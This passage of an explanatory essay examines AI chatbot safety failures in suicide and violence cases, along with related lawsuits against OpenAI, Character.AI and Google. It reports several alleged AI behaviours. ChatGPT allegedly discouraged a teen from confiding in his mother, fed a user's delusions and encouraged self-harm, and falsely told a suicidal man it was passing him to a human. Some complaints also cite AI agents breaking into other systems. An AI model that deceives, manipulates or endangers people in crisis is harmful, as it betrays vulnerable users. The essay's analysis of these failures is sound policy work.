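The family alleges that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI could have sent his messages to human reviewers but chose not to do this for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's description of its safeguards, published on the day of the lawsuit, partly fits these claims. It said that a small team reviewed conversations about harming other people, but described no such review for self-harm. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and parental alerts didn't exist until a month later. A classifier could block a bad reply, but OpenAI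 seems to have had no other process for acting on a flag on Adam's account.

Escalation was therefore the main failure, though the complaint describes others. The last photograph he sent, hours before his death, got a self-harm score of 0% despite months of related conversation. A record of earlier flags could have compensated for this detection failure. ChatGPT's memory feature had also stored that he was 16, but OpenAI had no teen mode. The family alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother, which would be a failure of response.

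OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had described suicidal thoughts going back years before he used ChatGPT, and had told the chatbot that people he asked for help ignored him. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of trying to find fault in everyone else.

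Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, but a reply that recommends a helpline may well mention suicide too. The 100 referrals are a reasonable defence against the charge that ChatGPT ignored him. They also suggest that it repeatedly detected the danger, and that the response had not escalated by the hundredth referral.

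Neither side's version appears to have been tested at trial yet. Many similar suits are now coordinated in one California proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the characters had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations, and that one of them stayed in character when he mentioned suicide.

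Character.AI was open to 13-year-olds and had no separate version for minors, so knowing his age would have changed little. It also had no working pop-up to show a helpline when someone mentioned suicide. The character responded to what he had said, but as a character in a story would. A separate classifier, with no role in the story, could at least have interrupted it to show a helpline. The failure was in the response, and the lack of a classifier made it worse.

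In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with her and several other families. The terms are not public, and no court decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

Around the time of the lawsuit, Character.AI introduced a helpline pop-up triggered by certain phrases. Two months later it announced a separate model for teenagers, and a year after the lawsuit it announced the end of open-ended chat for under-18s. The company had tried a simple detector and a milder age gate before it chose a strict one. The lawsuit was probably one of several reasons, since the company also mentioned questions from regulators and news reports when it closed the chats.

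### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned her account, but it did not tell the police.

This case involves both designs. A classifier found the conversations, and the ban was the strictest kind of user-level gate. The ban failed because she had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her. Like an exclusion register, a ban depends on recognising the same person when they come back.

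Even a perfect ban would only have kept her off ChatGPT. It wouldn't have warned anyone near her, and OpenAI would no longer have seen what she was planning. She could have opened another company's chatbot the same day.

The most important failure was in escalation. OpenAI said after the attack that the account had not met its standard for contacting the police, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

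Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. In *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, Weichel (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province. The Raine family could build its case from chats on their son's devices, but the province has no copy of the attacker's chats.

The word "imminent" is a problem on either account, because an attack eight months away is not imminent in the ordinary sense. Reviewers could have applied the standard correctly without alerting anyone.

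OpenAI later changed the standard. It told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it would have reported the account under its new criteria. The policy OpenAI published in April makes it easier to report someone who is vague about their plans. But it still requires an imminent risk, so it may not help much with someone who is months away from acting.

A looser standard will also send the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that one in 10,000 users banned for violent conversations would go on to kill, and that reviewers can pick out a group whose risk is 100 times higher. Only 1% of that group would go on to kill. By the decision rule described earlier, reporting the whole group would be worthwhile if a missed attack is at least 99 times as bad as a needless police visit. Many people would accept that ratio after eight deaths. But if a report prevented only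 one attack in ten, a missed attack would have to be nearly 1,000 times as bad.

It is unclear what a report to police would have achieved in this case. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns away and later returned them. A warning from OpenAI might have persuaded them to look again, or they might have added it to their existing records without acting on it.

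Altman apologised to the town, but the dispute has widened. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits in September. Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for these lawsuits, saying it had left mediation. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

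### Adults whom no age gate would cover

Zane Shamblin was 23 when he died by suicide in Texas in July 2025. He had spent his last night talking with ChatGPT and had told it what he intended to do. CNN, which reviewed the conversation, reported that ChatGPT first gave him a helpline number about four and a half hours into it. His parents sued OpenAI that November.

He was an adult already using the adult version, so even a perfect age check would have left him there. Slang or fiction didn't hide the danger either, so the failure was mainly in how ChatGPT responded. It gave relevant replies for hours before it offered him a number to call.

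ChatGPT also wrote at one point in the transcript that it was letting a human take over. When he asked whether it could do that, it replied that it couldn't. A false promise like this may be worse than none, because a person who thinks help is coming has a reason to wait instead of calling someone.

OpenAI has since added the trusted contact feature, which could have alerted a friend or relative if he had named one, though nobody can know whether he would have.

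Not all adults' cases begin with talk of suicide. A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and then encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If his account is accurate, a classifier for suicidal statements could have missed the early part of the conversation, when changing course might have been easiest. OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in August 2025. It said, for example, that if a user felt invincible after two nights without sleep and thought he could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore it with curiosity.

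### A false alarm that closed an account

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's infected genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the photos to Google, where a detector for child abuse images flagged one. Two days later Google disabled his account. He lost years of email and photos. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile provider.

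The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had investigated him and concluded that no crime had taken place. The investigator had trouble telling him so because the man's phone and email no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account.

The detector scanned images, not conversations, but the path from flag to action is the same. Detection failed first because nothing in the photo showed the medical reason for it, and human review didn't correct the mistake. Escalation then worked as the company intended. The resulting ban had no effective appeal, so a single wrongly flagged picture led to a permanent user-level gate.

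Google reported a father who was harmless, but OpenAI didn't report a user who later killed. One reason for the difference is that American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images they find, but imposes no general duty to report threats of violence. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it doesn't report the images. When it finds a threat, it mostly has to weigh the user's privacy against its own judgement of the danger, although it could still be sued for not reporting.

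The 13-year-old in Tennessee whose joke set off her school's monitoring software spent a night in jail, and a court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Several adults had handled her messages by then, and any of them could have stopped the case. Human reviewers may be a weak check on false alarms if they fear being blamed for missing a real threat.

### The state lawsuits

Ten American states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, starting with Florida. Florida's 10-count suit includes claims for deceptive trade practices and negligence, and cites Adam Raine's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

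Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They filed separately in their own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. The suits are therefore not the result of eight independent investigations.

These states mainly claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also point to safeguards that users can easily get round and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. Some of the complaints also cover largely unrelated matters, such as AI agents that broke into other companies' systems.

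The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and didn't take appropriate steps to find out which users were children. Addressing the second complaint can make the first harder to address, because most ways of finding out a user's age require more data about them.

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November in Multnomah County Circuit Court, asking for $2.035 billion (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches "Keeping Kids Safe" Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). Its allegations fit the four steps more closely. OpenAI requires users aged 13 to 17 to have a parent's consent, but Oregon alleges that it often fails to confirm this, which would be a failure of identification (OPB, 2026, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*). The state also alleges that ChatGPT for Teens didn't alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm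 or eating disorders, which could be a failure of detection or escalation. Common Sense Media's testers had reported much the same a month earlier, so the allegation may not be separate evidence. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in the state had prompted the suit.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before August, when OpenAI launched its teen mode. This timing affects what the suits can establish. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is less dangerous. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants rules for the whole industry instead of one company.

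The Raine family has to prove a connection between ChatGPT and one death, which is hard when a person had other risk factors. In the main consumer protection claims, a state can focus on whether the company's statements about its safeguards were true. That focus pressures OpenAI to make its alerts work as advertised, but it also gives every chatbot company a reason to promise less about its safeguards.

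The suits could also reveal numbers that individual cases can't. The states can demand internal records through the courts, showing, for example, how many flagged conversations reached a reviewer and how many led to an alert. Those records may stay private if the cases settle. In August, Meta settled a similar dispute with nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children.
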